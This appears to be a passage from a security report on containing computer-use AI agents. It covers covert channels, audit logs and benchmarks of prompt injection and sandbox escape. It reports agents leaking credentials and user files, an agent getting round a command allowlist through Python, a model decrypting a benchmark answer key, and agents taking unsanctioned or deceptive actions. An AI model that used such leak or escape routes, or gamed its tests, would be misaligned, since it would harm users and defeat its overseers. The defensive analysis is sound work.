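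Limiting covert channels does little good while permitted outputs go unchecked. An operator who spends a month reducing a timing channel from 10 bits per second to 1, but lets the agent email anyone, has hardly changed what an attacker can obtain. Rationing the messages would not help much either. Keeping the permitted output below 1 bit per second would limit the agent to about one 100-character message every 13 minutes. This would make it nearly useless for correspondence, and the first message could still carry a card number.

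A covert channel can carry more than the permitted output when that output is very small. Suppose an agent sends one reply a minute, chosen from eight approved replies. Each reply carries at most three bits, or an average of 0.05 bits per second. A covert channel of 1 bit per second could carry 60 bits in the same minute, twenty times as much.

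## Closing, slowing and auditing channels

A defender who knows roughly how much information each channel can carry can remove the channel, slow it, or leave it open and audit its use. Gligor calls these options elimination, bandwidth limitation and deterrence. Some channels can be removed with a small change that nobody notices, while closing others could leave most of a computer idle.

### Closing a channel

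A covert channel depends on something that two programs share. Tom Van Vleck, writing on Multicians, concludes that any resource the system allocates on demand is a channel, because one program's use of it can make another wait.

The direct remedy is to divide the resource in advance. In Millen's disk quota example, each classification level would get a fixed share of the disk, so a highly classified process could fill only its own share. But this wastes space. If two levels get 500 gigabytes each and one uses only 50, the other can run out while 450 gigabytes sit empty. Gligor similarly warns that dividing memory can slow the machine significantly.

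Some resources can be divided between security levels without slowing the system much. For example, UNIX programs can exchange messages through named objects, and the system can give each level its own set of names. The billing channel Lampson described is also easy to deal with. The operator can set the same fixed limits for everyone instead of billing individual users, or produce a separate bill for each security level.

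Hardware is harder to divide. Processors reach memory through a shared set of connections called a *bus*, and one processor's heavy use slows the others. The system can divide the bus by time, though it cannot give each program its own piece. In Gligor's scheme, programs may run simultaneously only if they have the same security level. On a machine with four processors and four waiting programs, three processors would sit idle if the programs all had different levels, but all four could run if the programs had the same level. Gligor therefore suggests letting administrators switch the scheme on and off.

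Van Vleck preferred to restrict the sender. Under his proposal, a user working at the Secret level could run only programs that someone had examined for Trojan horses and certified for that level. He expected this to be easier than checking an operating-system kernel. Certifying a computer-use agent would be much harder, because its behaviour depends on what it reads and nobody can examine all those web pages in advance.

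### Adding delay and noise

When a channel has to stay, the system can make it carry less information. Process numbering is an easy case. If the system numbers processes in order, a program can start two and tell from their numbers whether another program started one in between. Gligor puts this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can reduce that to a negligible rate with almost no overhead, provided there are enough numbers to choose from.

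Delays work best on channels that signal by using up a resource. The receiver gets an error when the resource has run out, and such errors are rare in ordinary work. Delaying these errors therefore seldom slows honest programs, but it repeatedly slows a program that uses them as signals. Delaying process creation would be a poor choice, because ordinary programs create processes all the time.

Gligor lists five UNIX operations that reach one shared file variable by nine routes. A delay in the low-level code common to several routes covers all of those routes, but it must be long enough for the fastest operation, so the slower ones wait longer than necessary. Separate delays in each operation could be shorter, but they require more code, and sometimes the operation cannot determine which channel an error belongs to. Gligor recommends adjustable delays, partly because the same channel runs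 faster on faster hardware.

Another option is to run extra programs that change the shared variable at random. Such interference can cut a channel's capacity by up to about 75%. Even then, the first Secure Xenix channel would carry about 12 bits per second, enough to leak a six-digit login code in under two seconds. The extra programs also slow the computer.

Noise from ordinary activity is also a weak defence. In about 1976, Van Vleck told a colleague, Bob Mullen, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen demonstrated one on a large Multics machine at MIT under average load. Text typed into one process came out of another a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter.

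### Blurring the clock

The receiver on a timing channel needs a clock to measure how long something took. Lipner's virtual clock would have hidden real time from programs altogether. Hu, at Digital Equipment, developed a compromise called *fuzzy time*, which makes every clock available to a program slightly inaccurate. Hu's team built it into the VAX security kernel, a virtual-machine system designed to meet the Orange Book's A1 class.

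Digital's engineers worried about fast hardware channels. Gray writes in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that one processor could signal to another at more than 1,000 bits per second through the load on the memory bus.

With fuzzy time, the kernel holds back every event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer signal or a notice that the disk has finished a job, and releases them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver gets about 50 signals a second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random schedule, so the sender doesn't know when the receiver's events will be released. A sender could try to compensate by using more kinds of signal, but doubling the bits in each signal requires squaring the number of kinds.

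The reported overhead was 5 to 6% of processor capacity in tests with several programs running. Gray points out that this figure is a poor guide to response times. A request to the disk waits for one tick and the reply waits for another, which could slow a database considerably. Programs that need accurate time might not work at all. The kernel also used random numbers so quickly that its designers settled for lower-quality ones, and an attacker who could predict them would undo much of the protection.

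The benefit is harder to measure than the drawback. Hu reported that the bus channel fell below ten bits per second, but this was the speed the team achieved when it tried to use the channel. Gray observes that such a test shows only that the capacity is at least that high, because an attacker might find a better method. Hu and Gray both found the true maximum too hard to calculate. Even an estimate for a tenth of a second would involve more than 10³⁰ possible inputs.

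Later work did not settle the question. Gray (1993) noted in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* that the channel's capacity depends on what the analyst assumes about the environment. Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy-time system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, though not necessarily through the bus. Trostle suggested several countermeasures, including a redesigned scheduler.

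Gray proposed an alternative called *probabilistic partitioning*, which leaves the clocks accurate. A hundred times a second, a random bit puts the bus into either a secure or an insecure mode. The more often the bus is in secure mode, the less information the channel can carry, and keeping the bus in that mode all the time closes the channel. Unlike fuzzy time, this method lets the designer calculate how much performance the system loses for each reduction in channel capacity.

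Digital cancelled its VAX security kernel in 1990, before adding fuzzy time to memory shared between virtual machines. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) considered fuzzy time for a modern hypervisor in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*. Modern processors make this harder because they give programs a cycle counter. A desktop also has less obvious clocks. A web page can include video subtitles that change every millisecond, so an operator who blurred only the system clock would leave a precise clock available.

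### The Pump

Random delays are easier to manage when all the traffic passes through one device. The US Naval Research Laboratory built such a device, the Pump, originally to copy data from a Low database to a High one. Secrecy rules allow data to flow in that direction, but Low needs an acknowledgement that each message arrived, and a Trojan horse on the High side can send information back by varying how long the acknowledgements take.

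A one-way fibre link would prevent this. In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997) call such a link unreliable because Low would never learn that a message had been lost. They also consider a filter that lets only acknowledgements through, but the timing of the acknowledgements would still form a covert channel, even with an ordinary buffer added to the filter.

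Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculated how much the timing could carry. Suppose the shortest possible wait for an acknowledgement is θ, and High chooses between waits of θ and 2θ. Shannon's equation for two signals of different lengths then becomes

*x*^(−θ) + *x*^(−2θ) = 1

and the capacity is log₂((1 + √5)/2) / θ, or about 0.69/θ. Allowing more lengths of wait raises the capacity towards a limit of 1/θ. If θ is 10 milliseconds, High could send about 69 bits per second with two lengths, and no more than 100 with any number of them.

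The Pump stores each message from Low in a buffer, sends Low the acknowledgement itself, and forwards the message to High separately. Sending fewer acknowledgements would be the simplest fix, but Low would then have to send fewer messages. The buffer alone is not enough, because when it is full, Low has to wait until High makes room. So the Pump also randomises the timing of its acknowledgements, basing the average delay on how quickly High has recently been responding. This keeps Low roughly at High's pace while hiding exactly when High handled each message.

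Kang and Moskowitz expected the Pump to cause almost no loss of performance when no Trojan horse is present. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011), however, describes the added delays as a penalty for honest users, and notes that the Pump reduces the leak without closing it.

Ogurtsov and colleagues found the Pump very hard to analyse. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) later showed that High can keep leaking information indefinitely, at some rate above zero, if the random delays have a fixed maximum. If they have no maximum, the method studied in the paper can send only a finite number of bits, though that might still be enough for a password.

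Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report in *The Pump* that the laboratory finished a hardware version of the Pump in January 2004. About 60 were in use at the time of their presentation, and each cost military customers $3,000. The secrecy protection depended only on the Pump itself, so software on the connected computers could change without weakening that protection.

*Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) limits the Pump to applications that need very little information in return. A computer-use agent usually needs a new screenshot after it acts, so a Pump could not sit between the agent and the application it is operating.

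A Pump could, however, connect two separate sessions. In the payroll example, an agent in a Low session could look up the tax rate and send it through a Pump to the High session. The agent would receive only an acknowledgement and never see the salaries. The Pump protects secrecy but not integrity, so the High session would still need to check that the rate was correct.

### Why audit logs are hard to interpret

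Auditing leaves a channel open and relies on the risk of detection to discourage its use. The Orange Book required systems to be able to audit storage channels but didn't require anyone to do so, which Gligor thinks weakens the deterrent.

To be useful, an audit has to show that someone used a channel and identify the sender and receiver. Ordinary logs often can't do this. In the Secure Xenix matrix, opening a file takes up an entry in the file table and can also reveal whether the table is full. A program that opens a file might therefore be sending a signal, receiving one, or just using the file. If the operation succeeds, the log entry can look the same in all three cases. An error is sometimes more informative, because it can show which resource was full.

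The log formats Gligor examined recorded the program, the file, their security levels, the operation and its result, but not the shared variable. Adding the variable helps but is not always enough, because one operation may involve several channels. Activity that looks like noise on one channel may be part of a message spread across several. Gligor cites work on Secure Xenix that offers solutions for storage channels, but considers some timing channels impractical to audit.

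An auditor who detects a leak may still not learn what was leaked, because the sender can encrypt the information first so that it looks random. The auditor may be able to estimate how fast the channel ran, but not what it carried or whether it carried a message at all. An auditor can confidently dismiss a pattern as noise only if it is a constant stream of zeros or ones.

Gligor notes that noisy channels are harder to audit correctly, so an attacker worried about detection might prefer one to a faster, noiseless channel.

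### Applying these responses to an agent

Published designs for agents and desktops include ways to close, slow and audit channels. Their evaluations mostly measure running time, memory use or blocked attacks, and provide little evidence of how much information can still get out.

| Measure | Published result | Still a recommendation or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable sessions | Asbestos isolated each user's state using about one and a half pages of memory | Trail of Bits recommends a fresh environment for each job, but gives no figure for leaks prevented |
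| Mediated clipboard | EROS implemented one in a server of fewer than 4,500 lines | Shapiro and colleagues suspected that covert channels carried less than in X, but did not prove it |
| Fixed-form replies | Nikolić and colleagues stopped every attack in their benchmark, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost | Their test concerned instructions coming in; using fixed forms to limit what goes out is an inference |
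| Limits on action rate | No capacity measurement for a screen-based agent | Anthropic's limits on outgoing data protect model weights, not short secrets |
| Logs outside the agent's control | Airlock's ledger added 3.6 seconds to the average task | Whether a reviewer would notice a leak |

A disposable session closes channels that depend on files or settings left behind for a later session. It does not stop leaks during the session, or leaks through memory and online accounts that survive it. It also leaves open hardware channels between customers whose virtual machines share a processor. Giving each agent its own physical computer would close those hardware channels, but the computer would sit idle whenever the agent was waiting for the model.

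A one-way clipboard lets text move from a Low window to a High one but not back, though an agent with access to both can still retype High text into the Low window. Any acknowledgement that tells the sender whether the paste succeeded can also carry information from High to Low, so it should reveal as little as possible.

Fixed-form outputs limit what an agent can convey through its choice of reply, but it can still leak information through the timing of its replies. The operator could reduce this timing leak by releasing replies at fixed times, in line with Lampson's enforcement rule. Users would then wait even for replies that were ready early.

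Limiting an agent's action rate matters most when the agent can run scripts, since clicking and typing are already slow. The operator can cap how often scripts act or remove them entirely. Removing them is easier to check, but it slows tasks that need many repeated steps.

### Permitted channels need a different response

Slowing suits covert channels because each signal tends to carry only a few bits, so an attacker needs many signals to leak much. Delaying the signals can therefore slow a leak considerably. It has very little effect on everyone else because honest programs seldom depend on these channels.

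Slowing email, by contrast, holds up the work the operator wants done, and the first message can still contain an entire card number. Random delays don't help either, because the recipient reads the text and doesn't need to measure when it arrived.

Limiting how fast a permitted channel can send data helps protect only very large secrets, such as model weights. For short secrets, the defender has to check what is sent and to whom, or withdraw the permission. Checking is easiest when the output has a narrow purpose. A program that releases an approved delivery date can reject anything that isn't a date, confirm that the date matches the order, and send it only to the customer who placed that order.

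Free text is much harder to check. A filter may recognise a card number but miss a sentence that implies a diagnosis, and a human reviewer may miss information hidden in the choice of words. If the operator cannot accept those failures, it should not let an agent that has read private records write to outsiders. A separate agent without access to the records could handle ordinary correspondence.

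### Logs of screens and actions

An agent's logs can be easier to interpret than the ones Gligor described. If they include screenshots and typed text, a reviewer can read an email and see its recipient. This helps find careless disclosures such as those in Goel and Gurevych's tests.

Covert use remains difficult to detect. Screenshots taken before and after a click do not record how long each disk operation took in between. The reviewer would also need detailed system logs, which have the ambiguities Gligor found in them. Even a complete recording of the screen would not show whether an innocent-looking sentence had a prearranged meaning.

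Logs also need protection. Niu and colleagues found credentials in an agent's log, so recording more can create another way for secrets to leak. Airlock's external ledger prevents an attacker from altering earlier entries, but an operator still has to restrict who can read them.

Finally, somebody has to review the logs and act on them quickly, which did not happen in the OpenAI incident. If a reviewer discovers a leaked card number the same day, the bank can cancel the card. There is no such remedy for a leaked diagnosis, so the operator needs a check for that kind of information before the message is sent.

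## Testing whether containment holds

A delay may be too short, or a network rule may let through more than its author intended. The operator can only find out by testing the system with the delay or rule in place. The Orange Book required such testing from class B2 upwards, where developers had to document how well their methods for slowing covert channels worked.

### The old standard

Gligor distinguishes a test from an estimate. Developers may calculate an upper limit on a channel's bandwidth before they address it, but a test always means measuring the running system after they add the fix. Testing can also confirm that a potential channel is real.

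Retesting is especially useful for fixes that an administrator can adjust. The first Secure Xenix channel took 21.15 milliseconds per bit, so adding a one-second delay to every bit would cut it from 47 bits per second to just under 1. If users complained and the administrator reduced the delay to a tenth of a second, the channel would carry about 8 bits per second, and the earlier test result would no longer describe the system.

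As Gray pointed out about fuzzy time, a measured rate shows only what the testers achieved, and an attacker may do better. Estimates err in the other direction. The true figure lies between the measurement and the estimate, so a careful developer reports both.

The test documents should record the conditions, set-up, data, and expected and actual outcomes. Gligor's rule that independent evaluators must be able to repeat the search for channels should also apply to measurements, because nobody should have to take the developer's word for either.

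An agent given the same task twice may go about it differently, so evaluators have to compare rates over many runs. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A tester who ran the prompt only once might have seen the one run in which Claude didn't send them, and reported that the system was safe.

### Attempts, boundaries and leaks

People who say that containment "held" may mean that the agent attempted nothing harmful, that the boundary stopped a harmful attempt, or that no information escaped.

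A boundary can hold while data still leaks, as when Claude uploaded a user's files to a stranger's account through Anthropic's own interface without escaping its virtual machine. GPT 5.6-Cyber did escape from a virtual machine, but the researcher was testing for an escape, so the result doesn't show how often a model would try it unasked. In Goel and Gurevych's office tasks, agents disclosed private information without being attacked or crossing a boundary.

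### Does the agent attempt something harmful?

In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues gave agents 492 risky tasks on a virtual machine and scored attempts at harmful acts separately from successes. In 254 of the tasks, the danger comes from the surroundings, such as a phishing page or a pop-up that appears partway through. In the other 238, it comes from the user, who might ask the agent to post misinformation. The researchers used a language model to judge from the record of each run whether the agent had intended the harmful act, and fixed rules to check whether it had happened.

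Across ten models, the agents intended the harm in 84.93% of runs and completed it in 59.64%, so in at least a quarter of runs the agent tried and failed. With forged login pages, agents intended the harm in 84.9% of runs but completed it in only 20.5%. Yang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that agents still struggle with computer tasks in general. If so, a low completion rate is poor evidence of safety, because a more skilled agent with the same judgment would do more damage.

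The researchers favoured tasks that often triggered the danger, and they made some dangers easier to trigger, so these percentages aren't estimates of everyday risk. The scores are also out of date, because the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from 2024 and 2025.

WASP is narrower, testing only prompt injection against web agents. Yang and colleagues list it as having 84 examples, run in a simulated browser environment with no access to the real internet. Nikolić and colleagues' masking system has since stopped every attack in a strengthened version of WASP, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish that system from a better one.

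In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) object that many such tests, including RiOSWorld and OS-Harm, make the danger too obvious. OS-Harm is a desktop benchmark that covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and model misbehaviour. Their own tasks have no attacker or malicious user. They kept the wording of ordinary requests from OSWorld and changed what was on the computer.

In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains entries from other sites. Deleting everything would satisfy the request but also destroy records the user never mentioned. There are 45 such tasks, each adapted from a task that the agent could complete in its original form. Scoring is based on the final state of the computer, including files, permissions and settings, and not on the agent's account of what it did.

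| Outcome on 45 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | With a second model approving each action |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Finished unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped by the second model | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another. It also halted a run that had been safe without it.

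That result is surprisingly poor, given how well the same supervisor model had done in a separate test on 324 single actions, which people had labelled as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. It classified 79.9% of them correctly, including every action from ordinary OSWorld runs. But it was right only half the time on actions from the altered tasks, which had also misled the agent.

A guard's score may not carry over to another test either. The guard DeAction reached 84% accuracy on its developers' own benchmark. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran it on a different test with the same underlying model, its accuracy was 58%, and it recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions.

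### Does the boundary stop it?

The most direct way to test a control is to run the same attack with the control off and then on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, did this for nine controls in six coding agents. They wrote 23 programming tasks and planted misleading instructions in the project files, tools and outside services. They separately checked how much of the legitimate work the agent finished and whether the attack took effect. They ran each combination of task, agent and setting ten times, for a total of 2,500 trials, using fresh containers and the same model, GLM-5.2.

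| Control | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Work checks that succeeded, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Restrictions on untrusted projects | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
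| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one agent) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |

Unlike the others, automatic approval removes a safeguard. When it was off, another language model reviewed the agent's requests, so the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how well human reviewers would do.

Network isolation was highly effective, but it also prevented a lot of useful work, almost all of it steps that needed the network. In one task, it blocked a package installation that the user wanted but that also sent data to the attacker.

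The list of allowed commands added almost no overhead but stopped only about half the attacks. In one trial it correctly blocked an unauthorised program, but the agent then ran the program through Python, which was on the list. In another trial the agent finished the same task without running the program, so getting round the rule had gained it nothing useful.

Averages hide large differences between products. Limits on file locations cut successful attacks from 100% to zero in Codex's command-line version but made no difference in Claude Code, where 97.5% of the attack checks succeeded with or without the limits. Both products have a control that fits the same description, so an operator has to test the control in the product they use.

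With network isolation on, none of the 40 attack checks succeeded against Codex. Even if the checks were independent, a true success rate of 7% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The checks came from repeated runs of only two tasks, so they were not independent and provide weaker evidence than 40 independent checks would.

Buyers may not know which controls a product has. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten controls in each of 40 coding products and could confirm only 205 of the 400 cases. In 109 of those, the control was off by default. For closed-source products, more than half of the cases remained unresolved.

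These trials all tested coding agents in containers with simulated services. An agent that clicks through a desktop may cause the same effects in other ways, which the trials did not cover.

#### Escaping the sandbox

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have tested whether models can escape the sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) notes that earlier surveys had catalogued over 200 weaknesses in container software, but nobody had a systematic way to evaluate whether agents could find and use them.

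AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 scenarios that range from simple configuration mistakes to flaws that take several steps to exploit. As in "capture the flag" hacking contests, an agent proves it has escaped its container by retrieving a hidden item. Each container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated from real systems. AISI also keeps a private set of tests for its own evaluations.

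When told to escape, the models often did so through common configuration mistakes. The largest ones also had some success with harder flaws, but none solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI thought would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a previously disclosed flaw. While the team was building the benchmark, however, one model found an unintended way out.

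These results date from early 2026, and newer models may do better. The set-up may also need review, because it relies on a virtual machine to hold an agent that has escaped its container, and Trail of Bits has since reported escapes from ordinary virtual machines.

*SandboxBench*, a related set of tests, has 15 challenges: eight on escaping containers, three on getting data past network filters and four on finding planted credentials. It comes closer than SandboxEscapeBench to testing for leaks as well as escapes.

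#### Checking that the test can fail

Passing a test means little if a broken system would also pass it. Zhu and Wang therefore tested their checks by deliberately breaking their own authorisation system. They introduced 24 faults into the list of routes and 720 into the code that translates requests into effects, and the checks caught all of them. A separate checker rejected all 26 faulty versions it was given. Zhu and Wang chose the faults, so the results don't cover mistakes that nobody thought of, but an operator can easily copy the method. For example, removing a rule from a test copy of the network proxy should make at least one test fail.

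### Does information leave anyway?

None of these benchmarks reports leakage in bits. RiOSWorld has 38 tasks on privacy leaks and counts the runs that went wrong. Zhu and colleagues planted a unique marker in some of their tasks and checked whether the attacker's server received it.

Searching for a planted marker is a good test for a stolen password or file, since finding the marker outside proves the leak. The test misses anything the agent rewords or conveys through its choices. An agent that can only choose among eight approved replies still conveys up to three bits with each one, so it could send a six-digit login code in seven replies, and a search for the code would not find it.

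To measure the remaining covert channels in bits, a tester would follow Gligor's procedure on an agent's desktop, switching the controls on, timing the signals that could still get through and stating the test conditions. For email and other permitted channels, the tester should instead check what the agent sent and to whom.

A defender needs both marker tests and measurements of timing channels. A marker test is quick enough to run after every software update. Measuring a timing channel takes specialist work and makes sense mainly where the permitted outputs are already tightly limited.

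### How many attempts the attacker gets

Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The same model could therefore be advertised as 99.9% or 94% resistant, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets.

Repetition alone could account for the rise. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

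1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.1% and *k* at 100, this comes to 9.5%, which is higher than the measured figure. Rounding may explain the difference, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. A model that resists an attack once may also tend to keep resisting it, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed. Either way, the two figures don't show how much the attackers gained by adapting.

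Which figure matters depends on the attacker's opportunities. An attacker who can send one email to one agent gets one attempt, while one who plants instructions on a popular web page gets an attempt every time an agent visits. At a 0.1% success rate, 10,000 visits would produce about ten successful attacks. An attacker who can keep editing the page and watch what happens is closer to the case of 100 adaptive attempts, and could make more than 100.

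An operator can reduce the number of attempts, for instance by blocking a website after the first detected attack there. But a claim based on the single-attempt figure is justified only if some such limit is in place.

Repeated attempts can also make a defence look more successful than it is. CaMeL-NOVA's best scores, for example, include any task that succeeded in at least one of several attempts.

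The results of boundary tests also depend on how much computing the model can use. AISI found that each doubling of the model's computing budget raised its success rate at escaping by roughly the same amount. AISI's tests stopped at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A sandbox that holds up to that limit may not hold against someone willing to pay for ten times as many tokens.

### When a test affects the real world

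Testing an agent with real internet access shows evaluators what it does there, but its actions may affect people outside the test. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that an agent had taken unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber test. The agent had accessed GitHub, a platform for software developers, and the institute notified the company. The agent had not escaped containment, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model provider's cyber safeguards. AISI considered the incident its clearest real-world evidence so far of autonomy and deception without specific prompting. In terms of the three questions, it was an attempt made with very few restrictions in place.

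The institute has since announced changes to the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remains. In September, AISI also reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Cutting off internet access during a test protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. A simulated website may lack the feature an agent would have misused on the real one. The agent may also notice that it is in a test. Anthropic has seen a Claude model work out which benchmark it was taking and use that knowledge to decrypt the answer key. A model that can recognize a test could also behave better during it than in real use.

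This problem is worse for tests of what an agent will try unprompted than for tests of whether a sandbox holds. The first kind requires a realistic setting and an agent that behaves normally. In the second, the tester can tell the agent to break out and give it plenty of time, and it doesn't matter much if the agent knows it is being tested, provided it really tries. An isolated laboratory can therefore produce strong evidence about a boundary, but evidence about an agent's inclinations has to come partly from monitoring it in ordinary use.

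### Why a pass expires

Models improve, so a sandbox that holds against one may fail against a later one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Operators should not rely on a guess about how long their own sandbox will hold, since even test designers can misjudge this.

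Anthropic finds that more capable models misread situations less often, but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An upgrade could therefore improve results on tests for careless mistakes and worsen results on tests of the boundary, so the operator has to repeat both.

The system around the model changes too. Anthropic warns that the owner of a remote tool can alter its behaviour at any time after a customer approves it. With a tool installed locally, the customer can inspect the code and stay on one version. A test that included a remote tool can therefore go out of date without the operator changing anything or knowing that the tool had changed.

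The same is true when somebody publishes a new flaw in the sandbox software. Every successful escape in SandboxEscapeBench used a known flaw, so a container that passed last month may fail today if the operator hasn't installed the latest fixes. A single setting can also undo a good result, as automatic approval did in Zhu and colleagues' trials.

Zhu and Wang tie their guarantee to one numbered version of a deployment, with a fixed list of the routes by which an agent can cause an effect. The guarantee doesn't cover a new route until someone has listed and checked it.

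A test result from one office may not apply to another, because, as Gligor argued, the acceptable amount of leakage depends on what the system is for. For example, a vendor's test on sample documents doesn't establish whether the product is safe for a clinic's medical records.

It makes sense to name the events that would invalidate a test result, such as a new model, tool, permission or published flaw, and to set a retest date in case nobody notices one of them. There is no established number of months after which a result becomes worthless.

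### What a claim of containment should supply

If a vendor can't supply an item in this checklist, the buyer can run the test themselves or assume the worse answer.

| Evidence | Source |
|---|---|
| The product version, and the security settings in force during the test | Zhu and colleagues |
| A dated list of the routes tested, and of known routes left out | Zhu and Wang |
| Separate figures for what the agent attempted and what it completed | Yang and colleagues |
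| Tests for data leaving through approved services, even when the sandbox holds | Anthropic |
| Measurements taken after the fix, with the conditions and the expected and actual results | Gligor |
| The capacity of each known covert channel that remains, in bits per second | Gligor |
| The attack success rate for a stated number of attempts, and whether the attacker could adapt | Anthropic |
| The computing budget of the agent that tried to escape | AISI |
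| Checks on the final state of files, permissions and settings | Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan |
| Results with the control off and on, including how much legitimate work the agent still finished | Zhu and colleagues |
| Attempts to reach the same effect through other permitted commands and tools | Zhu and colleagues |
| Proof that the tests fail when somebody deliberately breaks the system | Zhu and Wang |
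| A method that independent evaluators can repeat | Gligor |
| The changes that would require a new test, including changes to remote tools | Anthropic |
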